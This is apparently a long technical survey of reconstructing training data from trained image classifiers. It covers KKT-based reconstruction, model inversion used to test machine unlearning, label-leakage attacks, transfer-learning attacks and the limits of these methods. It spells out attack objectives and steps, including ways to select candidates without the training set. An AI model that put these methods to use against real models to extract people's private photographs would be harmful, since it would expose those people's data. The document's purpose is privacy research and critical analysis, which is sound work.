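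Partway through training, the generator produced fairly clear images of birds and frogs, but only abstract noise for classes that were harder for the teacher. The student trained on all of these images. In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments, the synthetic images had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 288, where identical collections would score 0. The student still reached 92.70% accuracy, just above its teacher's 92.25%, which shows that a substitute training set can work without looking like the original.

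For networks without batch normalisation, the best results now depend on outside knowledge. UniDFKD, the method in *Beyond Statistical Priors*, has a language model write 200 descriptions of each class from its name alone. A text encoder turns these descriptions into numbers that steer the generator. A loss term also favours images in which the evidence for the class lies near the centre, where objects in photographs tend to be. The table gives student accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. NAYER is an earlier method that also uses text, and DeepInversion runs without its statistics term when the teacher stores no statistics.

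| Teacher and student | DeepInversion | NAYER | UniDFKD | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 56.0% | 78.6% | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| ViT-S to ViT-T (transformers) | 3.6% | 39.3% | 71.2% | 83.2% |
| Swin-T to Swin-N (transformers) | 3.3% | 29.8% | 71.0% | 88.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-N (convolutional) | 19.4% | 39.1% | 83.4% | 86.3% |

A ready-made diffusion model is another source of outside knowledge. *PRISM* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by much the same group, used the teacher to guide Stable Diffusion. On the full ImageNet dataset, its ResNet-18 student reached 65.1%, compared with 69.7% for one trained on real photographs and 37% to 40% for three methods without a diffusion model. Figures from different papers are hard to compare. NAYER, for example, scored 38.6% in this test but 68.9% in the ImageNet comparison by Lyu and colleagues, who used a different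 teacher and student.

On a set of drawings, cartoons and other unusual renderings of ImageNet classes, the PRISM student scored 21.2%, slightly better than the 20.4% scored by the student trained on photographs. Part of this result probably comes from what the diffusion model learned from its own training images. The class name alone can determine much of what a diffusion method generates. Given the name "papillon", which in ImageNet is a small spaniel, an earlier method generated butterflies.

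### Inversion as a test of forgetting

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of selected data from a trained network without retraining it from scratch. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, which for a face recogniser may mean removing a whole class.

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, were early to use inversion to check unlearning. If the search still produces a picture of the class after unlearning, the removal has failed. Their unlearning method subtracts the weight updates made on every training batch that contained the data. They report that it protected against data leaks better than the other methods they compared, and that training the network further without the data didn't stop the leaks. *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025) describes a later test by Chundawat and colleagues, in which the search produced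 recognisable classes from the full network and random patterns from the unlearned one.

Judging inverted images by eye only works if they were recognisable before unlearning. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that for networks such as LeNet and ResNet-18 the images looked like near-random noise even before unlearning, so they measured the network's confidence instead. Before unlearning, the network was about as confident about the inverted images as about real images of the class, and the researchers concluded that it treats them as representative of the class. That seems too strong, because the search maximises this confidence, so any successful fooling image would pass the same test.

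The change after unlearning is more informative. When the researchers retrained a network without one class and ran the search again, confidence for that class dropped sharply but stayed high for the others, presumably because the retraining included no examples for which a high score on the missing class was correct.

Zheng and colleagues turned this into an attack that needs only the unlearned network. The attack runs the search for every class from several random starts, keeps each class's best result, and flags classes whose confidence is well below average. With access to the weights, it correctly sorted 98.5% of classes into forgotten and retained when the network had forgotten one class, and 91.2% when it had forgotten three. On one dataset, its success fell steeply once the network had forgotten more than four classes.

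A version of the attack without access to the weights scored 77.8% for one forgotten class. The paper compares its results with a guessing rate of 50%, but the datasets have ten classes, so by the paper's formula, always answering that no class was forgotten would score 90% when one class was forgotten and 70% when three were. The attack with access to the weights clearly beats these scores. The version without access scores below 90% for one class and only slightly above 70% for three.

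The attack worked just as well on networks retrained from scratch, which had never been trained on the missing class, so low confidence is a sign that the unlearning worked. It can still reveal that someone asked for their data to be deleted, but the attacker gets no picture of that person.

High confidence after unlearning would be harder to interpret, because fooling images can also produce it. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) address a similar problem with a control. They feed random vectors rather than images into the network's last layer, relabel the vectors that get the least confident answers as the forgotten class, and retrain only that layer. If the network then recognises real photographs of the class, its earlier layers must still separate that class from the others.

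This can also happen in a network that never saw the class, because features learned from other classes may be enough to identify it. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the result for a retrained network. For some unlearning methods, a difference remained, which is better evidence of a leftover trace. The researchers state that this difference doesn't establish that the network memorised the training samples.

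The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) notes that class-level reconstruction can show whether a network retains the meaning of a category, but is too coarse to verify that the network has forgotten one sample, such as a single photograph that someone has asked to have deleted.

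## A direct comparison on networks whose training sets are known

If activation maximisation doesn't return training examples, either the weights don't contain them or the search can't find them. Haim and colleagues could tell these possibilities apart in 2022 because they ran activation maximisation and their own method, KKT-based reconstruction, on the same small networks and had the complete training sets to check the results against.

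### Twenty points and 500 images

One network, with three layers of 1,000 neurons each, classified points in the plane. Its 20 training points lay on a circle with alternating labels. Activation maximisation, which pushed the output up for one class and down for the other, found 7 of the 20 points. KKT-based reconstruction started from 100 random points and found all 20, with small errors.

Recovering seven of the 20 training points is a good result for activation maximisation, and the layout probably explains it. Each point has neighbours from the other class on both sides, so the output has to fall and rise again between one positive point and the next, and a single example can have its own peak. The seven recovered points lay at local maxima or minima of the output. At the other 13, the output presumably kept rising or falling beyond the example.

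Two other networks classified images. One was trained on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs to tell animals from vehicles, and the other was trained on 500 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. Each had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and a single output, positive for one class and negative for the other. Both classified every training image correctly. On new images, the CIFAR-10 network was 77.6% accurate and the MNIST network was 88.0% accurate.

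Haim and colleagues made 40,000 images from each network by activation maximisation, using many starting points and settings. Most runs ended at similar noisy or blurry images, which the researchers think are probably class averages. KKT-based reconstruction returned dozens of images that closely resemble individual training images, apart from some noise.

The researchers judged the activation maximisation pictures by eye and didn't report SSIM scores for them, so a few of the 40,000 might match a training image fairly well. But the pictures look so alike that they could hardly match dozens of different photographs.

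The first layer did not simply store the training images either. Each neuron there has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be displayed as a picture. Of the 1,000 pictures in each network, at most three or four looked like a training image.

### Why the weights depend on the training examples

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights, Φ(θ; x) its output for input x, and y the label, which is +1 or −1. The product q = yΦ(θ; x) is positive when the network is right, and larger when it is right by more. Training minimises the logistic loss,

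the sum over training examples of log(1 + e^(−q_i))

This loss never reaches zero. After the network has classified every example correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the weights larger, which raises all the scores. Each step adds to θ a small multiple of

Σ_i y_i ∇Φ(θ; x_i) / (1 + e^(q_i))

where ∇Φ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The weights are therefore their starting values plus a long sum of gradients at the training examples.

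Examples with lower scores contribute more. An example with a score of 5 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10. If the weights grow until both scores double, the ratio rises to about 22,000. Late in training, nearly all the change comes from the examples with the lowest scores, so training mainly raises those scores, which increases the margin.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and separately Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, proved a precise version of this. Their theorem covers homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by a positive factor a multiplies the output by a^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without skip connections qualify if they have no biases after the first layer. Suppose such a network trains with infinitely small steps and at some point classifies every example correctly. The direction of its weights then approaches a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker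 (KKT) conditions for this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to q_i ≥ 1 for every training example

This is the search for the shortest weights that get every example right by at least 1, as in the earlier example with four points. At the solution, no small change can shorten θ without pushing some score below 1. That is possible only if θ is a sum of the gradients of the scores that equal exactly 1, with coefficients that are never negative:

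θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇Φ(θ; x_i), with λ_i ≥ 0, and λ_i = 0 unless q_i = 1

In a deep network, these conditions can also hold at points that don't have the largest possible margin. This doesn't matter for reconstruction, which needs only the equation.

The four-point classifier satisfies it. Its output is w·x, so the gradient with respect to w is the point x itself. If every example has the coefficient 1/18, and the two negative examples change sign because of their labels, the sum is

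(1/18) × [(2, 1) + (1, 2) + (2, 1) + (1, 2)] = (6, 6)/18 = (1/3, 1/3)

which is w.

### Solving for the examples

An attacker who has the network knows θ and can compute ∇Φ at any input. The unknowns are the examples x_i and their coefficients λ_i. Haim and colleagues start with a set of random candidates and adjust them and their coefficients together to minimise

‖θ − Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇Φ(θ; x_i)‖² + 5 Σ_i max(−λ_i, 0) + a range penalty

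The first term measures how badly the candidates account for the weights. The second penalises negative coefficients, and the third penalises pixel values below −1 or above 1. No term favours smooth or natural-looking images.

The attacker doesn't know how many training images there were, but an overestimate is enough. For a network trained on 500 images, Haim and colleagues used 1,000 candidates, half with one label and half with the other. The extra candidates do no harm, because they can duplicate others or have a coefficient of zero.

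The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so it gives the search no direction. The researchers replaced this slope with a smooth S-shaped curve during the search. Each run took 100,000 steps, or about half an hour on one graphics processor. They made 100 runs with different settings, which produced 100,000 candidates per network.

Each weight in the network gives one equation. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million weights, while 1,000 candidate images, each with 3,072 pixel values and one coefficient, make about 3.1 million unknowns. The equations therefore plausibly contain enough information to find the images, though having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

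### Why activation maximisation misses these examples

An example that scores above the margin has a coefficient of zero, so it doesn't appear in the equation. The weights depend on the examples with the lowest correct scores, while activation maximisation looks for the input with the highest score. Even if the search passes close to an example on the margin, it keeps going and can go far past it, as it did on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Mejia and colleagues attacked.

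Stopping the search at the margin wouldn't solve the problem, because almost none of the inputs with that score are training images. For a CIFAR-10 network, these inputs generally form a surface of 3,071 dimensions. A training example on the margin differs from the rest of the surface because its gradient with respect to the weights contributes to the weighted sum that gives θ. Activation maximisation follows one output and never computes that gradient, whereas KKT-based reconstruction has to find inputs whose gradients together account for millions of weights.

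The experiments are consistent with this explanation. For every training image, Haim and colleagues plotted the SSIM of its best reconstruction against the network's output for that image. The good reconstructions, those with an SSIM above 0.4, were of images on the margin.

This pattern is also good evidence that the method recovers particular examples. With 100,000 candidates, some would resemble a training image by chance. But matches that occur by chance, or because a candidate resembles a class prototype, should be at least as common for images the network classifies easily, and the method fails to recover those images.

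### Limits of the 2022 experiment

Haim and colleagues used the training set both to find the matches and to improve them. They stretched every candidate to the full brightness range. Then, for each training image, they averaged the closest candidate with any others nearly as close and computed the SSIM of the average. Averaging improves the picture, but an attacker without the training set couldn't choose which candidates to average.

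An attacker would need another way to find a few dozen good images among 100,000 candidates, some of which are only noise. In the two-dimensional experiment, the researchers got a clean result by removing near-duplicates and points with coefficients below 5. They didn't show that this works for images.

The training was also unusual. The networks went through the data a million times, and their first-layer weights started much closer to zero than usual, with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The researchers varied these conditions:

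- After only 10,000 passes through the data, the reconstructions were about as good.
- Training on small batches of images instead of the whole set also left images that the method could recover.
- A network with biases in every layer, which the theorem doesn't cover, still gave good reconstructions.
- With ordinary starting weights, the reconstructions were worse, even for networks trained on only 10 or 50 images.
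- Larger training sets made reconstruction harder.

The method did not work on convolutional networks, although the theorem covers them.

### More classes and weight decay

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, removed some of these limits. To handle more than two classes, they replaced yΦ in the equation with the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class.

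They counted a reconstruction as good if its SSIM was at least 0.4. From networks trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, they got 40 good reconstructions with two classes and 101 with ten. Their explanation is that a network with more classes has more examples on the margin.

The ten-class network classified only 32% of new images correctly. By the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, a network that predicts weakly is a poor source for learning what a class looks like, but individual training examples were still recovered from this one. Recovering a class's appearance and recovering individual examples can therefore depend on quite different properties of a network.

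Buzaglo and colleagues also found a simpler route to the equation. Many networks train with weight decay, a penalty of ½c‖θ‖² on large weights. When training has converged, the gradient of the total loss is zero:

Σ_i ℓ′_i ∇Φ(θ; x_i) + cθ = 0, so θ = −(1/c) Σ_i ℓ′_i ∇Φ(θ; x_i)

Here ℓ′_i is the derivative of example i's loss with respect to the network's output. The weights are again a sum of gradients at the training examples, but this derivation doesn't need the theorem about margins. It also works for regression, where a network predicts a number and there is no margin. Each coefficient depends on how steeply that example's loss changes, so the examples the network fits badly tend to have the largest coefficients. These examples were the easiest to recover in the experiments.

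Weight decay made the attack work on networks with ordinary starting weights, and at some strengths it exposed many more images than the small starting weights did. It also made reconstruction possible from a small network with one convolutional layer followed by two fully connected layers.

The size of the training set remained a serious limit. With 10 training images, the method recovered all of them from networks of modest width. With 500 images and two classes, it recovered no more than 8% from any network. In the largest test, which used 5,000 images and a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, it recovered some images at lower quality. None of these networks had skip connections or was trained on randomly altered copies of its images, as larger classifiers usually are.

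*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) still describes such attacks as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks. *TLDR* (Suhail, Gupta and Sethi, 2026) reports reconstructions from more varied classifiers trained on much larger datasets, though it calls the results "training-like" data.

### Many training sets fit the same weights

Haim and colleagues wrote that it wasn't entirely clear why their search ended at real training images, since the equation might have other solutions. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that the equation has infinitely many solutions if the attacker knows nothing else about the data. They constructed other solutions by merging and splitting examples.

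In the four-point example, the two positive examples (2, 1) and (1, 2) each have the coefficient 1/18. One point with twice the coefficient can replace them:

(1/18)(2, 1) + (1/18)(1, 2) = (1/6, 1/6) = (1/9)(1.5, 1.5)

The merged point (1.5, 1.5) also scores exactly 1, so it lies on the margin like the two points it replaces. It points in the same direction as the blend that activation maximisation returned. On a linear classifier, KKT-based reconstruction can therefore return much the same blend.

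Splitting works in reverse. The example (2, 1) can give way to (102, −99) and (−98, 101), each with the coefficient 1/36. Both score 1, and together they contribute as much to w as (2, 1) did. The two new points could be any distance apart. In general, an example x with coefficient λ can become two points:

x + αν with coefficient λβ/(α + β), and x − βν with coefficient λα/(α + β)

where ν is a direction and α and β are positive distances.

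In a ReLU network, these replacements work only within limits. As long as the same neurons are active, the gradient ∇Φ has the form Ax + c, with a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector c. Two examples in such a region then satisfy

λ₁(Ax₁ + c) + λ₂(Ax₂ + c) = (λ₁ + λ₂)(Ax̄ + c)

where x̄ is their average, weighted by their coefficients. They can merge if they have the same label and activate exactly the same neurons. Two different photographs probably seldom do this in a network with 2,000 hidden neurons, and Refael and colleagues don't measure how often it happens. Splitting needs only one example, but both new points must activate the same neurons as the original and get the same classification.

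In a two-layer network, an example can still split into two points any distance apart if some direction ν is perpendicular to every training example. According to the KKT equation, each first-layer neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training examples, so they are also perpendicular to ν. Moving a point along ν therefore doesn't change any neuron's input. Every example can split into two distant points that are still on the margin, so knowing the margin wouldn't help an attacker rule them out.

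Such directions always exist when there are fewer training images than pixels. The 500 CIFAR-10 images that Haim and colleagues used leave at least 2,572 of them. Their networks had three layers, but the argument about the first layer still applies. But the limit on pixel values restricts how far such a split can go, since a large enough change along ν pushes some pixels out of range.

### Which networks determine their examples

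*Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that what the KKT equations determine about the training examples depends on the activation function, the operation each neuron applies to its input. In a two-layer linear network, the equations determine only the sum Σλ_i y_i x_i, which is why examples can be merged and split so freely in the four-point example. If each neuron squares its input, the equations determine only the matrix Σλ_i y_i x_i x_iᵀ, and different sets of examples can also produce the same matrix.

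With cubes or higher powers, the equations can determine every example on the margin. This doesn't contradict Refael and colleagues, because their merging and splitting rely on the straight pieces of a ReLU, and a cubic function has none. The proof assumes that the examples are linearly independent and have length 1, and it needs a very wide network. With cubes, the network needs at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons for inputs of d numbers, or about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 images.

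*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for networks in which only the last layer is trained. If the network is wide enough, any exact solution to the reconstruction problem must contain a point close to each training example. The proof covers smooth, bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid and assumes that all examples have the same known length.

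### Testing weaker knowledge of the data

An attack may not end at one of the other solutions even though they exist, so Refael and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a two-layer network on 500 random points in 784 dimensions, all at distance 1 from the origin. They then ran the attack with candidates starting at various distances from the origin. Starting at distance 1 represents an attacker who knows where the data lie.

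The further the starting distance was from the correct one, the further the five best reconstructions were from the training points. The attack's objective ended between 330 and 332 in every run, so an attacker couldn't use it to tell a good run from a bad one. However, an exact solution would bring the objective to zero, and the paper doesn't give the objective's value for the real training set. The poor runs may therefore have become stuck instead of reaching an alternative solution.

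The unused directions probably explain some of the effect. The 500 training points leave at least 284 directions in which none of them has a component. In these directions, the equation requires only that the candidates' contributions cancel out, so individual candidates can have nonzero values. Candidates that start far from the origin can therefore keep large errors there, while those that start close to it have little error to begin with.

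A second experiment used the CIFAR-10 network from 2022, modified to behave as if a constant had been added to every pixel in its training images. With a constant of 0.5, the reconstructions looked like averages of several training images. With a constant of 5, the attack failed completely. Refael and colleagues suggest adding a secret constant to training data as a defence, but acknowledge that an attacker might work it out from the network.

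This experiment is less convincing because the researchers modified an existing network instead of training one on shifted images. They changed its first-layer biases so that it gave each shifted image the output it had given the original. They treat this as equivalent to retraining, which seems wrong. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel value that the weight multiplies, so adding 5 to every pixel changes the gradients. The shifted images then generally don't satisfy the KKT equation for the modified network, and the attack may have failed for that reason rather than because the attacker didn't know the shift.

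### Whether longer training protects the data

The abstract of *No Prior, No Leakage* also states that networks trained more extensively are less susceptible to reconstruction. This claim rests on theorems about two-layer networks, since none of the experiments varies the length of training. One theorem gives a distance by which an example x can always split along a direction ν, provided its classification doesn't change:

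the minimum over neurons j of |w_j·x + b_j| / (ε + γ|v_j| Σλ_i)

Here w_j and b_j are the neuron's incoming weights and bias, v_j is its outgoing weight, ε measures how far the network is from satisfying the KKT equation, and γ measures how far the training examples extend along ν. If γ is zero, the guaranteed splitting distance is inversely proportional to ε, so further training that made ε ten times smaller, with the other quantities unchanged, would make that distance ten times larger.

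The theorem shows that alternative solutions can lie further away after longer training, but it does not show that the attack is more likely to end at one of them. Haim and colleagues reported that longer training improved their reconstructions, although the difference between 10,000 and a million passes was small. Their results give no sign that longer training protects against the attack in practice.

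### How both papers can be right

Refael and colleagues show that the equation alone doesn't identify the training set, but Haim and colleagues show that the equation and a little outside knowledge can be enough to recover many of the examples. Their search used some information about the data, although they describe the method as needing no additional information. It penalised pixel values outside the permitted range. They had also subtracted the average image before training, so the real images were spread around zero, where the candidates started.

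In the four-point example, an attacker who knows that every example has length √5 can rule out the merged point (1.5, 1.5), which is too short, and the distant points from splitting, which are far too long. The only points of length √5 that score exactly 1 are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the only ones that score −1 are the two negative examples. Given the same length, activation maximisation returned the blend (1.58, 1.58), because it maximised the score instead of matching it to the margin. In the plane, a length and a score narrow a point to two possibilities at most, but an image has thousands of pixels, so an attacker needs the other equations as well.

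Refael and colleagues go too far in saying that exact copies of training examples appear "only by chance". The result depends on where the search starts, but chance wouldn't produce dozens of close matches concentrated on the margin.

An attacker can't rely on the objective to confirm a result. When Shen and colleagues ran the 2022 attack on a network trained on 500 images, the objective kept falling, while the match with the training images improved at first and then got worse. An attacker who waited for the lowest value would have ended up with poorer images than one who stopped earlier.

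Shen and colleagues improved several attacks by splitting candidates during the search. When a candidate stops improving, their program replaces it with two slightly different copies if this lowers the objective. A candidate that has settled on a blend of two training images could then separate into both. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the best results in one test, 21 had a higher SSIM with splitting than without. Poor reconstructions changed little.

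Golbari and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the attacker knows much more. The attacker has a large pool of real images, including at least some of the training set, and wants to know which ones the network trained on. The images are fixed, so only the coefficients are unknown. If there are fewer images than weights and the images' gradients are linearly independent, the KKT equation has at most one solution, and images with large coefficients are probably training examples. The method is therefore a membership test, and it can identify a training image only if the attacker already has a copy of it.

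## The same comparison on pretrained features and on symmetric networks

The networks that Haim and colleagues attacked in 2022 took pixels as input and had no built-in symmetry. Two studies from 2024 ran activation maximisation and KKT-based reconstruction on other kinds of network. Gilad Yehudai co-authored all three studies.

### Small classifiers on top of large networks

Someone with only 100 labelled photographs rarely trains an image classifier from scratch. They usually use transfer learning, which means converting each photograph into a list of numbers (a feature vector) with a large network that others have already trained, then training a small classifier on those vectors. Oz and colleagues asked whether the photographs can be reconstructed from the small classifier.

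The comparison used four pretrained networks. ViT was trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, DINO and DINOv2 on images without labels, and CLIP on images paired with text. Each network turns a photograph into 768 numbers. A small classifier with one hidden layer of 500 neurons was trained on these numbers for 100 photographs, 50 per class, while the pretrained network stayed fixed. One task was to tell animals from plants and fungi, and the other was to tell five dishes, including churros and Caesar salad, from five others, including pizza and paella.

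These classifiers were useful, unlike most of those in earlier KKT experiments. All but one were more than 95% accurate on new photographs, and DINO on food reached 85%.

The attacker has both networks. The attack works in two stages:

1. *Recover feature vectors.* Start from 500 random vectors and adjust them until they satisfy the KKT equation for the small classifier. Between 50 and 100 runs with different settings give 25,000 to 50,000 candidates.
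2. *Turn a vector into a picture.* Search for an image whose feature vector points in the same direction as the candidate.

The second stage maximises the cosine similarity

F(s)·v / (‖F(s)‖ ‖v‖)

where F(s) is the feature vector of the image s and v is the candidate. Oz and colleagues compared directions because the recovered vectors often had the wrong length. An earlier version of this search, which minimised the squared distance between the vectors, could return an unrecognisable picture when the length was wrong.

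The program uses a technique called a deep image prior. It feeds noise into an untrained convolutional network, takes the output as the image, and changes that network's weights rather than changing the pixels directly. Such a network produces smooth, connected shapes more readily than static, so it acts as an image prior without having learned from any photographs. One inversion takes 20,000 steps, or about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.

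### What activation maximisation returned

Oz and colleagues tried activation maximisation in two ways. In the first, they changed the 768 features until the small classifier assigned high confidence to the chosen class. They then used the training set to pick the results closest to real training vectors, and inverted those as in their own method. In the second, they optimised the image through both networks at once, using the same deep image prior, until the small classifier reached high confidence.

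Both searches produced pictures that were "somewhat semantically related to the training classes", whereas many of the pictures from KKT-based reconstruction clearly resembled a particular training photograph in content. The researchers compared the methods by eye and gave no similarity scores for activation maximisation. Still, the search over features had a fair chance of doing well, because it used the same inversion method and the selection favoured vectors close to the training data.

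That search can fail because the small classifier accepts any list of 768 numbers, including lists that no photograph would produce. Raising its output can therefore lead away from the features of real images, much as a search over pixels leads away from photographs. Searching over images avoids these impossible vectors. But the classifier only distinguishes animals from plants, or one group of dishes from another, so a high output doesn't require any particular bird or salad. These classes also have no typical member, because they group things as different as churros and Caesar salads.

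The KKT results had the same pattern as in 2022. The closer a training photograph was to the boundary between the classes, the better its recovered feature vector tended to match the original, whereas activation maximisation moves its input away from that boundary.

Reconstruction did not require long training. In a test with DINO on food photographs, the number of good reconstructions began to rise after about 1,000 training steps and levelled off at about 2,000, while accuracy on new photographs was still improving at 10,000. This is also evidence against the idea that longer training protects the data.

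The method did poorly when the small classifier was a single linear layer, which is a common choice in practice. Oz and colleagues suggest that such a classifier has too few weights. It has about 770, but reconstructing 100 feature vectors and their coefficients means solving for 76,900 unknowns. The classifier with a hidden layer has about 385,000. More weights alone might not help, because Shen and colleagues showed that for linear networks the KKT equation determines only a weighted sum of the examples.

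### Finding good candidates without the training set

Inverting 25,000 candidates at 30 minutes each would take about 17 months on one processor. For their main results, Oz and colleagues inverted only the 40 candidates that best matched a training vector. As in 2022, an attacker without the training set could not select candidates this way.

They then replaced this step with clustering. Good candidates tend to occur in groups because separate runs arrive at nearly the same vector. For a DINO classifier trained on food, they sorted 25,000 candidates into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, averaged each of the 45 largest clusters, and inverted only those averages. This would take less than a day. Many of the resulting pictures resembled a training photograph whose vector was in the same cluster.

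If there are too many clusters, even the largest ones are small and no longer indicate training examples. Oz and colleagues tested different numbers of clusters on the CIFAR-10 network from 2022 and found that a wide range of them gave many images with an SSIM above 0.4. Clustering makes the attack much more realistic, although the attacker still can't be sure which of the 45 pictures show real training examples. For CLIP, the attack also needed the length of each true training vector, which the researchers hoped to replace with general statistics.

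### What the features leave out

Even a perfectly recovered feature vector may not be enough to reconstruct the photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, about 196 for each feature. To see how much this limits the attack, Oz and colleagues inverted the true feature vectors of the training photographs. The inverted images differed visibly from the photographs, and some of the attack's reconstructions looked more like these images than like the originals. In those cases the attack had recovered the vector well, and most of the error came from converting it back into an image.

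What the reconstruction loses depends on how the large network was trained. In *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), researchers applied the earlier, squared-distance version of this inversion to DINOv2's summary vector for a photograph of a dog. The resulting picture had the right texture and general content, but the dog's pose and position were wrong. They had expected this, because DINOv2's training teaches it to give the same summary when someone crops, flips or recolours a photograph. Such a reconstruction can look like a prototype even though the vector came from a single photograph.

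Reconstructing images from CLIP was harder still. Oz and colleagues got poor pictures with the deep image prior, and *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that the same technique was unstable on CLIP and often gave an image of a single colour. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that a direct search over pixels gave uninterpretable pictures from an ordinary CLIP model but recognisable ones from a model trained to resist adversarial examples. CLIP's features may therefore contain more about a photograph than an ordinary search can recover.

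Oz and colleagues instead gave the recovered CLIP vectors to a diffusion model trained to generate images from such vectors. The images look natural even when the vector is inaccurate, in which case they may show the right kind of object but not the actual training image. As with the face attacks, realism alone does not prove that a reconstruction is accurate.

### Testing matches against a second training set

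A reconstruction can resemble a training photograph by chance, and the chance grows with the size of the training set. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, illustrate this with an attack that ignores the classifier and always returns the same image. If a random photograph has probability κ of being close enough to that image to count as a match, the attack succeeds on a training set of N photographs with probability

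1 − (1 − κ)^N

With κ = 0.02, that is 18% for 10 photographs and 55% for 40.

They therefore also measure a false-positive rate, which is how often a reconstruction matches a photograph in a different random set of the same size. This is close to the standard Melis and colleagues proposed.

In Maciazek and Allison's own attack, the attacker trains many classifiers on known data, then trains another network to produce a training image from a classifier's weights. The attack uses neither activation maximisation nor the KKT equation. It requires knowing how the owner trained the classifier, the number of training examples and the kind of data they came from. In one test, the classifier used features from a pretrained network to recognise a single person's face.

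With 10 training photographs, 44.1% of reconstructions matched a training photograph and 0.3% matched one in the other set. With 40 photographs, the figures were 34.1% and 10.2%. When the researchers tightened the definition of a match until false positives fell to 1%, the success rate with 40 photographs was 4.3%. Success fell similarly for digits and CIFAR-10 images.

The result for 10 photographs is strong evidence that a method can recover individual training samples without maximising a class output. Oz and colleagues didn't report the same comparison. They found a link between reconstruction quality and the margin, so chance is an unlikely explanation for their best matches, but a second set of photographs would show how many of the looser resemblances are due to chance.

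### Networks that ignore reflections and rotations

DINOv2 learned to give a photograph and its mirror image similar features. Other networks are designed to treat the two identically. Elbaz and colleagues attacked such networks and found that the architecture can also cause blended reconstructions, even when the class has clear individual examples and there is no pretrained feature space.

A network is invariant under a set of transformations if applying any of them to an input leaves the output unchanged. The orbit of an image is the set of all versions that the transformations produce. An ordinary photograph has an orbit of two images under left-right reflection, itself and its mirror image, and an orbit of eight under quarter turns and reflections together. The orbit average is the pixel-by-pixel average of the images in the orbit. For a photograph of a face turned to the left, the average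 under left-right reflection shows two overlapping faces turned in opposite directions.

To make a network f̃ invariant, Elbaz and colleagues averaged its output over the orbit:

f(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f̃(gx)

where the sum runs over all transformations g, including the one that does nothing, and |G| is their number.

### Two propositions about the search

Their first proposition is that neither attack can distinguish an image from its transformed versions. For activation maximisation, this follows directly from f(gx) = f(x). The KKT equation uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Since x and gx have the same output for every setting of the weights, their gradients are also equal, and replacing any candidate with a transformed version leaves the objective unchanged.

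Training on the mirror image of a photograph would therefore have given exactly the same weights, so no attack can recover which version the owner used. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) includes a related example from chemistry. If someone rotates every molecule in a dataset so that its dipole, the direction in which its charge is displaced, points the same way, an ordinary network can use this alignment to predict the dipole, but a network whose output rotates with its input can't use it.

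This loss of information alone hardly protects anyone. With eight versions, the attacker lacks at most three bits per image, and any of the eight would reveal the photograph.

The second proposition concerns the steps of the search. A reflection or rotation also reflects or rotates the gradient, so ∇f(gx) = g∇f(x). Two searches that start from mirror-image noise therefore remain mirror images of each other. Now suppose the current image is already symmetric, so that gx = x. The next image is x + η∇f(x), where η is the step size, and transforming it gives

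g(x + η∇f(x)) = gx + η∇f(gx) = x + η∇f(x)

The next image is symmetric as well. So the search can never lose a symmetry that the image already has.

### The propositions with two pixels

Suppose images have two pixels, (a, b), and the only transformation swaps them. The training image (2, 1) then has the orbit {(2, 1), (1, 2)} and the orbit average (1.5, 1.5).

A linear classifier whose output doesn't change when a and b are swapped must have the form f = c(a + b). If the only negative example is (−2, −1), the maximum-margin solution has c = 1/3. The earlier four-point example, where (1, 2) was a separate training point, gave the same classifier. *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks* (2023) proves more generally that, for a certain kind of linear network, building in a symmetry gives the same result as adding all the transformed copies to the training data.

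The gradient is (1/3, 1/3) everywhere. A search that starts at (0.3, −0.1) and takes six steps of size 1 reaches (2.3, 1.9). The pixels still differ by 0.4, but that difference is now small compared with their values. If the length is fixed at √5, the search ends at (1.58, 1.58), a slightly brighter version of the orbit average.

KKT-based reconstruction has the same problem here. When the output is averaged over the orbit, the images (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.5, 1.5) all give the same gradient with respect to the weights, (1.5, 1.5). The KKT equation therefore doesn't constrain the difference between the two pixels, so a candidate that starts near zero keeps its small initial difference and ends close to a symmetric image.

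For other functions whose value doesn't change when the pixels are swapped, the search can make the input less symmetric. Let f = (a − b)². At (1, 1) the gradient is zero, so a search that starts there stays there, as the second proposition requires. At (1.1, 1.0) the gradient is (0.2, −0.2), and a step of size 0.1 leads to (1.12, 0.98), which is less symmetric. Starting at (1.0, 1.1) leads to (0.98, 1.12), the same result with the pixels swapped.

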